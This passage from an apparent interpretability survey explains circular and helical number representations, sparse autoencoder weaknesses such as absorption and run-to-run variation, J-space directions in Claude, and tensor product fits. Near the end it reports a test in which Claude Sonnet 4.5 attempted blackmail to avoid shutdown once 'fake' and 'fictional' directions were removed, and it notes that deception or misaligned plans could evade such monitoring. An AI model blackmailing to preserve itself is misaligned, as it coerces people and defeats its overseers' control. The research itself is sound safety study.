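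The arcs between days were also nearly empty. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, and adding "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

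In ordinary text, the vectors for the seven weekdays form distinct clusters once the shift caused by the surrounding text is removed. Gupta and colleagues used 16-word-piece excerpts from web pages, in which the vectors for any one weekday were at first widely scattered. They replaced the final weekday of each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removed the shift common to all seven days. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

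They are cautious about how far low sensitivity identifies genuine states, and the concept they studied has only seven values. They also point out that a model can have a circle without computing with it. For this they cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who conclude in *Arithmetic in the wild* that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts by base-10 addition. If this holds for the same questions and layers, it conflicts with the account of Engels and colleagues. An intervention that changes the answer shows that later layers respond to the position on the circle, but those layers could convert the position to an ordinary number before adding.

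### Character counts and numbers

To continue text with lines of fixed width, a language model must track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count along a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Attention heads rotate the curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues supported this account by intervening on the model's activity, and found character sequences that disrupt the counting and therefore the line breaks.

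Numbers in addition problems lie on a more complicated curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe it as a generalised helix. The vector for a number a is a weighted combination of a itself and of

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each T gives a circle on which positions repeat every T numbers. The numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a point on the circle for T = 10, but they differ in the term in *a*.

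Kantamneni and Tegmark's main test replaced the vector for one number in an addition problem with the helix's version of another number and checked whether the answer changed to match. This worked for numbers left out of the fit, and the helix did better on them than a standard compression method that assumes no particular shape. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to work with any arrangement. Removing the helix's directions from a layer harmed addition about as much as removing the whole layer. The helix alone was not enough for some other tasks with numbers, and they conclude that the models' representation of numbers has additional structure.

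*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) proposes instead that models represent a number by its decimal digits. The paper starts from models' arithmetic errors, which are spread over the digits, as when 633 becomes 833. If a model represented a number's size, its wrong answers should be close to the right one. Using linear probes and interventions, Levy and Geva found a separate circular representation for each decimal digit.

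The two accounts mostly agree about the last digit. Three of the helix's four circles depend only on that digit, because their periods (2, 5 and 10) all divide 10. The accounts differ on the tens digit. A circle for the tens digit has ten positions and puts 40 through 49 at the same one, while the position on the helix's T = 100 circle shifts slightly with each number. The table gives the angles between two numbers on these circles, assuming digits and numbers are evenly spaced.

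| Numbers | Tens-digit circle | Helix circle, T = 100 | Last-digit circle in either account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 and 49 | 0° | 28.8° | 72° |
| 49 and 50 | 36° | 3.6° | 36° |

A model could hold both, since its vectors have thousands of dimensions and the helix leaves some of the structure unexplained. The accounts conflict only if each is meant to describe everything the model uses. To distinguish them, an investigator could move the vector for 41 to the position of 49 on the T = 100 circle and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If later layers use only the tens digit, the answer shouldn't change.

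### Named possibilities with amounts attached

The Mess3 network can be described in symbols even though it has infinitely many belief states, but the description needs amounts as well as names. It uses three names, an amount for each, and a rule for updating the amounts when a letter arrives. This description passes the closure test exactly, because the old belief state and the new letter determine the next belief state. A finite set of cells fails the test, and adding more cells can reduce the error but not eliminate it.

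The weekday results also combine discrete names with amounts, but differently. Gupta and colleagues gave their models sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the sentence favoured one day. The activations stayed near the direction of one of the two candidate days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the uncertainty grew. For days two apart, the distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. In this plane, the direction indicates a day and the distance indicates something like confidence in it. A linear belief state would instead average the vectors for the possible days, so an even split between Monday and Wednesday would point towards Tuesday.

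Numbers and character counts are whole numbers, so a list of labels could in principle replace the curve. The curve is still useful because it predicts cases outside the list, as the helix did for the numbers left out of the fit. This is evidence that the relations between numbers matter to the model, but not that the model uses the points on the curve between 41 and 42.

Even where the amounts are clearly continuous, the network doesn't fully determine the names. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same strings with the same probabilities. For Mess3, infinitely many of these have just three states. If a slightly larger triangle is drawn around the same fractal, its corners also define a valid source, and a linear formula converts that source's belief states into the original ones. Because the fit between activations and belief states is linear,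 it works equally well for both triangles. Generating the strings requires three hidden states, but neither the strings nor the linear fit determines which three.

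## Do sparse feature dictionaries find the concepts a network uses?

Sparse feature dictionaries find many directions that affect what a network does, but they don't find one definitive list of its concepts. The list changes with the size of the dictionary, the random starting values used in training and the rule that decides which entries are active. In the experiments on belief states, researchers knew which hidden states to look for because they had built the source. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder to propose one.

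### How a sparse autoencoder works

From an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder calculates

f = σ(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c.

Each number in f is the strength of one dictionary entry, and the matching column of D is that entry's direction. The function σ sets most strengths to 0, and an entry is active if its strength is above 0. The rebuilt vector x̂ is therefore a fixed vector c plus a weighted sum of a few directions. Training adjusts E, D, b and c. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain, it does so by minimising a loss of the form

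L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, S penalises the use of many entries, and λ sets the balance between the two. (Some versions add a third term to revive entries that never become active.)

The common versions differ in σ and S. In the ReLU version, σ is the ReLU function and S is the sum of the strengths. The JumpReLU version gives each entry its own learned threshold, and S is the number of active entries. The TopK version keeps the k largest strengths and needs no S.

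Penalising the sum of the strengths makes them too small. Suppose x is exactly one unit-length direction with strength 1. The ReLU version then minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength comes out as 0.9 instead of 1. The newer versions are partly an attempt to avoid this error.

### Discrete sets and continuous strengths

The discrete part of the description is the set of active entries. Take a dictionary for points (x, y) on a plane, with two entries whose strengths are ReLU(x − 0.1) and ReLU(y − 0.1). The lines x = 0.1 and y = 0.1 divide the plane into four cells, where neither entry is active, only the first is, only the second is, or both are. The points (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) are in the same cell, but the entries' strengths are 0.7 and 0.2 at the first point and 0.2 and 0.7 at the second. The autoencoder's training determines where the borders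 between cells lie, and the behavior of the network under study may not change at them.

A real dictionary has far too many cells to use as a list of symbols. The largest one that Leask and colleagues studied for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, had 98,304 entries, with about 44 active at a time. There are about 10¹⁶⁵ ways to choose those 44, so almost every vector in a long text could have its own set of active entries. Researchers therefore usually interpret one entry at a time. Each entry divides the space into two cells, and a label such as "starts with S" is a claim about which inputs fall in the cell where the entry is active.

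### What the rebuilt vectors leave out

To run the replacement test on a dictionary, researchers feed the rebuilt vectors to the later layers and measure how much worse the model predicts text. A common score is the loss recovered,

R = (L_average − L_rebuilt) / (L_average − L_original),

where the three terms are the model's prediction losses when it receives the average vector at every position, the rebuilt vectors and the original vectors. Leask and colleagues give these figures for one layer of GPT-2 Small:

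| Entries | Average number active | Mean squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 94.9% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 96.3% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger reduces the error by 58 per cent, but the first doubling reduces it by 0.50 and the last by only 0.07. For Gemma 2 2B, a newer model from Google, a dictionary of 16,384 entries recovers 98.0 per cent.

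These percentages look better than they are because the baseline, a model that receives the same average vector everywhere, predicts very badly. Suppose the loss is normally 3 and rises to 8 with the average vector. Recovering 97 per cent of that increase still leaves the loss at 3.15, so the model typically gives the correct next token about 14 per cent less probability than it normally would.

Some of the error comes from information that a dictionary misses. The GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries has one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 entries has nothing similar. On text where that entry is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. Adding entries may not remove all of the error, however. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Engels and colleagues that some of it cannot be decomposed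 linearly.

Experiments on individual entries often avoid this problem by adding the leftover error back to the rebuilt vector. Chanin and colleagues did this to keep the model's output unchanged, so they could then switch off one entry and measure its effect. Success in such an experiment is evidence about that entry, but the leftover error may still contain other things the model needs.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine entries

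If a dictionary listed a network's basic concepts, enlarging it should add missing concepts and leave the existing ones unchanged. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Some entries reduced the smaller dictionary's error, so they carried new information. Others increased it because they duplicated information already present, so they could only replace similar entries.

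Leask and colleagues sorted the entries quickly using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, they counted an entry as new if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest.

The entries that were not new were often more specific versions of entries in the smaller dictionaries. In an earlier example, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text. But some entries in the larger dictionaries each resembled several entries in the smaller ones, which suggests that training had combined them.

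Such combinations reduce the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along separate directions at right angles. Six entries are enough, with two active for each object. The penalty for a blue square is then 2λ, since "blue" and "square" each have strength 1. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single entry for "blue square" can rebuild it with strength 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. With room for nine entries, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has one for each coloured shape. It rebuilds the vectors just as well, but has no separate entries for the colours and shapes that make up the network's representation.

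To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the correct direction from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

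This is good evidence that many entries are not basic units, but it doesn't identify the basic ones. The second dictionary explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. Its training also rewarded sparsity, so its entries could be combinations too. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general and recommend trying several for each task.

### Entries with unexpected gaps

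The same penalty can make an entry stay inactive on some inputs its label should cover. Chanin and colleagues studied an entry in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. Another entry, for forms of the word "short", was active instead.

Chanin and colleagues tested whether the "short" entry had taken over the information about the first letter, which they call absorption. They trained a linear probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" entry pointed only slightly in that direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main entry's. But it was active at about five times the main entry's usual strength, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter.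 After they removed the probe's direction from the entry, switching the entry off had no significant effect.

They then reproduced it in a simulation with four known features, whose directions were at right angles to each other, and a dictionary with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then changed only that condition, so that feature 1 never occurred without feature 0. The entry for feature 1 now pointed along the sum of both directions, and the entry for feature 0 stayed inactive whenever feature 1 was present.

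The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. When both features are present, the penalty is 2λ for two separate entries and 1.41λ for one combined entry. Feature 1 never occurs alone, so the combined entry is never wrong. In the simulation, feature 0 occurred in 25 per cent of cases and feature 1 in 5 per cent, so the entry for feature 0 missed a fifth of the cases it should have covered. The dictionary didn't recover the true features even though they were linear and sparse, as the method assumes.

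Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in dictionaries with more entries and in those with fewer entries active at a time. None of the published dictionaries they compared with the linear probe identified first letters as accurately as the probe did. A first-letter entry that misses "short" does little harm, but an entry for deception could have similar gaps, which would be hard to find without already knowing which cases to check.

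### Different runs, different entries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both used the same text in the same order, and only the random starting point differed. Entries have no natural order, so an algorithm matched them one-to-one across the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. A pair counted as shared if matching by detector (the entry's row of E) and matching by direction (its column of D) both produced that pair, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

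Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared between the two dictionaries. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in each still appeared in none of the others. Some unmatched entries were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly reliably where the entry was active. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10. On average, though, shared entries were easier to describe than unmatched ones.

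Two dictionaries with few shared entries can still contain much the same information. Suppose one run has entries for small, blue and square, and another has one entry for "small blue square". If the first three directions are at right angles, the combined entry has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, to each, which is too low to count as a match. Yet both dictionaries can reconstruct the vector for a small blue square. The low overlap is therefore strong evidence that the entries depend on the starting point, but weaker evidence that each run finds different facts about the network.

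More agreement between runs would not prove that the units were correct either, because several runs can all produce the same wrong units if those units lower the loss. Longer training increased the overlap, larger dictionaries reduced it, and ReLU dictionaries agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that runs shared more than 90 per cent of entries, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption in dictionaries trained with the same kind of penalty.

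### The shape of an entry's cell

The choice of σ also determines which concepts a single entry can pick out. A ReLU entry is active when a weighted sum of the activation vector's numbers exceeds some threshold, so it is active for exactly the vectors on one side of a flat border. If three concepts lie along a line at 1, 2 and 3, an entry can be active for 3 alone, or for 2 and 3, but not for 2 alone, because no single flat border separates 2 from both 1 and 3.

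Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out what each version requires to give every concept its own entry. They also designed a version, SpaDE, that compares how far a vector is from each of a set of reference points.

| Version | Where an entry is active | What it requires of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | on one side of a flat border | a flat border separates each concept from all the others |
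| TopK | in wedge-shaped regions around certain directions | concepts differ in direction and have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a reference point, compared with the other points | concepts are separated by distance |

One test used artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. It scored dictionary entries by F1, which reaches 1 only if an entry is active on all of a concept's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a flat border could separate from the rest, but no more than about 0.5 on one that it couldn't. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

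A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK uses the same number of entries for every input, and it explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when that number was larger than the cluster's dimension. A number of entries that is enough for a simple concept can therefore be far too small for a complicated one.

SpaDE also did best on DINOv2, an image model. Some of its entries perfectly matched a class of pictures, such as French horns or petrol pumps. But Hindupur and colleagues chose the classes, so a perfect match doesn't show that DINOv2 itself uses these categories. They don't claim SpaDE is the best version in general, since it makes its own assumption about distances. Their experiments do show that a search for a concept can fail because of the dictionary's formula.

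### Covering a curve with many entries

Some representations are curved, such as the circle that represents the days of the week in language models. Feature strengths can't be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to rebuild every point on the circle, and three evenly spaced ones are enough. It can also use many more, with each covering a short arc.

In a small experiment with points on a circle, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that ReLU dictionaries slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more entries. This happens because the loss penalizes the sum of the strengths. If n directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the points halfway between two neighbours need the largest total strength, 1/cos(π/n), which falls towards 1 as n grows.

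| Entries on the circle | Highest total strength |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.000 |
| 4 | 1.414 |
| 8 | 1.082 |
| 16 | 1.020 |
| 32 | 1.005 |

Each doubling of the number of entries lowers the loss a little, and the total approaches 1 without reaching it. The number of entries that cover the circle therefore depends on how many are needed for other features, not on the circle itself. Rotating all the entries together works equally well, so the borders between them need not match any distinction the model makes.

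*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways a dictionary can capture a curved set. If concepts are directions, as in ordinary sparse autoencoders, a fixed group of entries captures the set when their combinations include all of it. If concepts are points, the entries are landmarks along the set, and their pattern of neighbours reproduces its overall shape. In the first case, individual entries don't have to mean anything by themselves. Someone labelling entries one at a time could describe 32 separate concepts and miss the circle they form.

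### The part of a model's activity that can be put into words

Sparse autoencoders choose directions by how well they rebuild activation vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, chooses them by their effect on what the model might say. Its experiments use Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, the method calculates

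J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

the average effect that a small change to the activation vector at position t has on the final layer's vector at the same or a later position t′. The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each direction indicates how the activity at that layer tends to make the model produce that token, now or later.

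These directions form a dictionary whose labels come from the model's own vocabulary. The paper uses "J-space" to mean the set of vectors that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. Its content is meaningful mainly in the middle layers, starting about a third of the way through the model.

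The small J-space part of the model's representations had most of the effect in several experiments. In one, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, without writing it, and then named it. The researchers split the representation of each item into its J-space part, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped one item for another in each part separately, keeping the size of the change equal. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

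That result is partly a product of the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The evidence from unspoken reasoning steps is stronger. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. When the researchers exchanged the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, they built representations of the unspoken step without using the J-space directions, then split each into a J-space part and a remainder. Exchanging the J-space parts changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, and exchanging the remainders did so in 28 per cent. When they kept the J-space content fixed, the remainders' rate fell to 6 per cent, so most of the remainders' effect had passed through the J-space at later layers.

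The model also uses the other 90 per cent or more of its activity. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. When the model continued text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places with no number words in the J-space. Number words appeared there when a question required the line's length.

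Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, even over a wide range of layers, barely changed how well the model answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and found answers in a text. But it reduced the model's accuracy on questions that require an unspoken step almost to zero.

These results show that the fraction of variance explained is a poor measure of importance. A dictionary could in principle rebuild 90 per cent of a vector's variance and miss the part on which the model's silent reasoning depends. The paper also found that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features lie close to the J-space. The others mostly concern grammar and low-level bookkeeping. A list of a model's features therefore mixes things the model can report with things it uses but doesn't normally put into words.

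The J-space directions are not a definitive dictionary either. There are more of them than the vectors have dimensions, so the same vector can be decomposed in many ways. The limit of 25 is also a convention. Each direction stands for a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a list of active words doesn't show how they relate. At some middle layers, the next layer amplified the autoencoder features closest to the J-space even more than the J-space directions. The researchers take this as a sign that their directions only approximate the ones the model uses.

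### Useful without being unique

A dictionary can support a correct prediction even if a different dictionary would support it equally well. To predict the effect of switching off an entry, we need to know what its direction does in the network, but not whether it is a basic unit. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating a sparse autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

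Several applications support this view. Leask and colleagues report that researchers have used sparse autoencoders to recover a known circuit in GPT-2 that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Others have used transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that approximates what a layer does to its input, to simplify circuit analysis. Even in the study of absorption, where the entry for "short" was a poor basic unit because it mixed the word with its first letter, switching that entry off revealed where the model kept the information about the letter.

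The J-space directions have also been useful for safety testing. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. As it read, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. With those directions in place, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of runs it said in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs and said the situation was a test in 3 per cent. The experiment shows that these directions helped to prevent blackmail, and this would hold even if another dictionary divided the same activity differently.

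Conclusions drawn from inactive entries need much more evidence. A model may be deceiving someone even when no entry for deception is active. The entry may fail to activate in some cases where it should, another training run might have found an entry that this dictionary lacks, or the information may be in the leftover error. The J-space has the same limitation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic enough to bypass the J-space, and that a plan whose key concept has no single-token name might not show up there clearly.

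## How well can symbol structures stand in for a network's vectors?

A formula built from symbols can often replace a network's vectors with little loss of accuracy when the inputs are short and regular. McCoy and colleagues found this in small networks that rearrange letters and in a language model working on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Each symbol in the formula has a position, unlike the entries of a feature dictionary. A close fit still doesn't show which symbol structure a network uses, because several structures can fit the same network.

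### Binding words to positions

The formula is a tensor product representation, a method that Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), proposed for writing symbol structures as vectors. A structure consists of fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are their positions. Every filler and every role has its own vector. For the two nouns in "cats chase dogs", we could choose

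cats = [2, 1], dogs = [0, 3], subject = [1, 1], object = [1, −1].

To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role. This operation, the tensor product, gives a small table (a semicolon starts a new row):

cats ⊗ subject = [2 2; 1 1]

dogs ⊗ object = [0 0; 3 −3]

Adding the tables gives [2 2; 4 −2], which represents both nouns in their positions. The same steps for "dogs chase cats" give [2 −2; 4 2], so the order of the nouns changes the table.

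We can recover the subject by unbinding, which here uses the vector [½, ½] because its product with the subject role is 1 and its product with the object role is 0. Multiplying each row of [2 2; 4 −2] by this vector and adding gives [1 + 1, 2 − 1] = [2, 1], which is "cats". Using [½, −½] instead gives the object, [0, 3], which is "dogs". Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If both roles had the same vector, the table would contain only the sum of the two nouns, and we couldn't tell which was the subject.

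A network's vector is a list and not a table, so McCoy and colleagues add a final step:

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the fillers and their roles, the matrix W turns the table into a list of the right length, and b is a fixed vector. W also allows for stretched or rotated coordinates, which make the numbers look different without changing the structure, much as heights in feet differ from heights in metres.

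### Symbols as an approximation

Smolensky (1988) had already claimed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that symbolic accounts of networks are approximations. On his view, the numbers in a network correspond to finer features than the concepts people use to describe a task, and the network computes by satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once. Hard rules can describe its competence, roughly what it would do under ideal conditions, but its actual performance typically deviates from them.

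McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, defend limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, such as unlimited training or zero noise, and only approximate them in practice. They contrast it with two older positions. Eliminativists regard symbols as a rough and often misleading summary of what networks do. Implementationalists hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one. Implementationalists would therefore expect the correct symbolic formula to replace a network's vectors without loss, while limitivists would expect small errors.

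### Fitting the formula

The method for testing this is called DISCOVER. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) first applied it to recurrent networks that read a string of digits and reproduce it. McCoy and colleagues explain the method with a recurrent network that reverses lists, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The network's encoder compresses the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the output from that vector.

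McCoy and colleagues treat the letters as fillers and choose a role scheme, a rule that gives each letter a role. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the mean squared error between the formula's vectors and the encoder's, without using the decoder. For the replacement test, they feed the fitted formula's vectors to the decoder. The score, called approximation accuracy, is the share of outputs that fully match the right answer, rather than the network's usual answer.

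| Role scheme | Roles in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Q is first, M second, Z third, C fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | C is last, Z second-to-last, and so on | 6 |
| Bidirectional | Q is first and also fourth-to-last, and so on | 21 |
| Wickelroles | M is between Q and Z, and so on | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | every letter has the same role | 1 |

With bidirectional roles, the approximation accuracy was at least 99.98 per cent for each of ten reversing networks. Accuracy was nearly as high with right-to-left roles, but low with left-to-right roles.

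McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list of one to six letters, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. A standard transformer gives each letter its own vector, so they also built a version whose decoder can read only the first vector, which forces that vector to represent the whole list. Bidirectional roles fitted all twelve combinations of network and task. The averages were all above 99 per cent except for the modified transformer on reversal, which averaged 97.3 per cent. The bag-of-words scheme always did badly.

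The fit was worse for networks that sort letters alphabetically. Input order doesn't matter for that task, and the bag-of-words scheme now did fairly well. But even the best scheme averaged only 93.5 per cent for recurrent networks and 87.1 per cent for standard transformers. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may only approximate the structure, or may use roles nobody tried.

### Full stops in seven language models

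McCoy and colleagues next examined the vectors that seven open language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, produce at full stops. A language model has no decoder that writes out the sentence from this vector, so they trained a new network to do it. The network recovered simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. For lists of three to five nouns it was usually right more than 85 per cent of the time, and for complex sentences more than 50 per cent.

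They then gave this network the formula's vectors. On the simple sentences, the formula with the roles subject, verb and object scored 100 per cent. On the lists, the formula with bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. On the complex sentences, bidirectional roles did better than roles based on grammar, even when the new network had to produce a grammatical analysis. The full stop therefore seems to mainly encode word order.

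For complex sentences, the formula's vectors often worked better than the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the new network was right 71 per cent of the time with real vectors and 96 per cent with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and the formula's vectors a clean one. The new network learned only from real vectors, so they must contain whatever it relies on, at least to some extent.

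However, the formula starts from the sentence itself, so it can restore words or positions that are hard to read from the real vector. The two sets of outputs must also differ on at least 25 per cent of the sentences, so the formula fails a strict replacement test, as did the automata that outperformed their recurrent networks. Since the network reading the vectors was new, its success doesn't show that the language models use the structure.

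### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the structure by replacing vectors inside GPT-OSS and letting the model write its own answer. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences in the passive voice, in a different tense or as questions. They replaced the vectors of every input token except those in the fixed instructions, at all 25 layers.

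In the best role scheme for all six tasks, each token's vector represents the token and everything before it, and the roles are designed for the task. The largest loss of accuracy was 2.36 per cent, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector represents only its own token did worse, so the vectors seem to combine several words or numbers.

The arithmetic result is surprising because the formula adds a separate contribution for each token and never multiplies two numbers. GPT-OSS must therefore do the multiplication in 7 + −6 × 3 later, while it writes the answer. Even if the model's own vectors normally contain partial results such as −18, the model can do nearly as well without them.

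Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar answers, though. GPT-OSS solved 76 per cent of the syllogisms. A formula with the same score could get entirely different syllogisms wrong, and the two would then disagree on 48 per cent of all the syllogisms. Ruling this out requires comparing their answers one by one.

### Editing part of a vector

If a vector is a sum of filler–role pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest alone. Write v for the network's vector and p for the formula's contribution from one pair. Then

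v(Q M Z) − p(third: Z) + p(third: U) ≈ v(Q M U).

McCoy and colleagues made such edits and checked whether the output changed to match. The edits almost always worked in the letter networks. In GPT-OSS, they tried 31 kinds of edit 100 times each, and the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

Some edits changed a filler. For example, when GPT-OSS was given −2 + 3 × −4 and the edit replaced 3 with 8, a successful edit would change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. Other edits changed a role, for example by moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. These edits succeeded for 98.0 per cent of adjectives, 95.8 per cent of relative clauses and 89.2 per cent of prepositional phrases.

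Each edit also changed the vectors of later tokens, because the formula assumes that they represent the edited word too. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word's own vector, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and to spread information about structure over many tokens.

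An edit that moves a word could succeed by changing only the word's position in the sentence, not its grammatical role. To check this, McCoy and colleagues paired edits that change position in the same way but grammatical role in different ways. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place, out of the phrase that modifies the subject and into the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it out of the object and into the phrase that modifies the object. If only position mattered, each edit would also work on the other sentence. For this pair, each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other.

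The difference between matching and swapped edits was less clear for sentences with relative clauses. When an adjective moved earlier in the tense task, the swapped edits still worked in 39 and 61 per cent of cases, compared with 98 and 100 per cent for the matching edits. The evidence supports McCoy and colleagues' conclusion that the edits respond to sentence structure, but in these sentences the edits also seem to depend partly on word order.

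These edits, like the experiments on single dictionary entries, leave unchanged any part of the vector that the formula doesn't capture, so their success doesn't show that the formula describes the whole vector.

### New combinations

The experiments so far do not show that networks bind fillers to roles. A network could instead have an unrelated vector for every pair, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". With enough dimensions, the formula can still match that network's vectors by learning each pair separately.

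McCoy and colleagues showed this with an encoder that gives each letter–position pair its own random vector. The formula fitted the encoder well on pairs used in the fitting but failed completely on new ones, because the vector for A in first place, for example, can't be predicted from the vectors for A in second place and C in first place. For an encoder built as a real tensor product representation, the formula worked on both old and new pairs.

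They therefore left some pairs out when fitting the formula to the trained networks, then tested it on inputs containing those pairs. Suppose a list of six letters has three unseen pairs. A formula without binding could at best put the three familiar letters in place and guess the order of the other three. Those three letters have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so the formula would be right one time in six. With n unseen pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

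The formula did better than this for every kind of letter network except standard transformers that interleave, and for all seven language models except in some of their first layers. To discourage the formula from learning pairs separately, McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that leaves unneeded dimensions of the filler and role vectors unused. The table shows the penalty's effect in GPT-OSS for inputs with two unseen pairs, where the baseline is 50 per cent. The figures come from the same examples used to set the penalty's strength.

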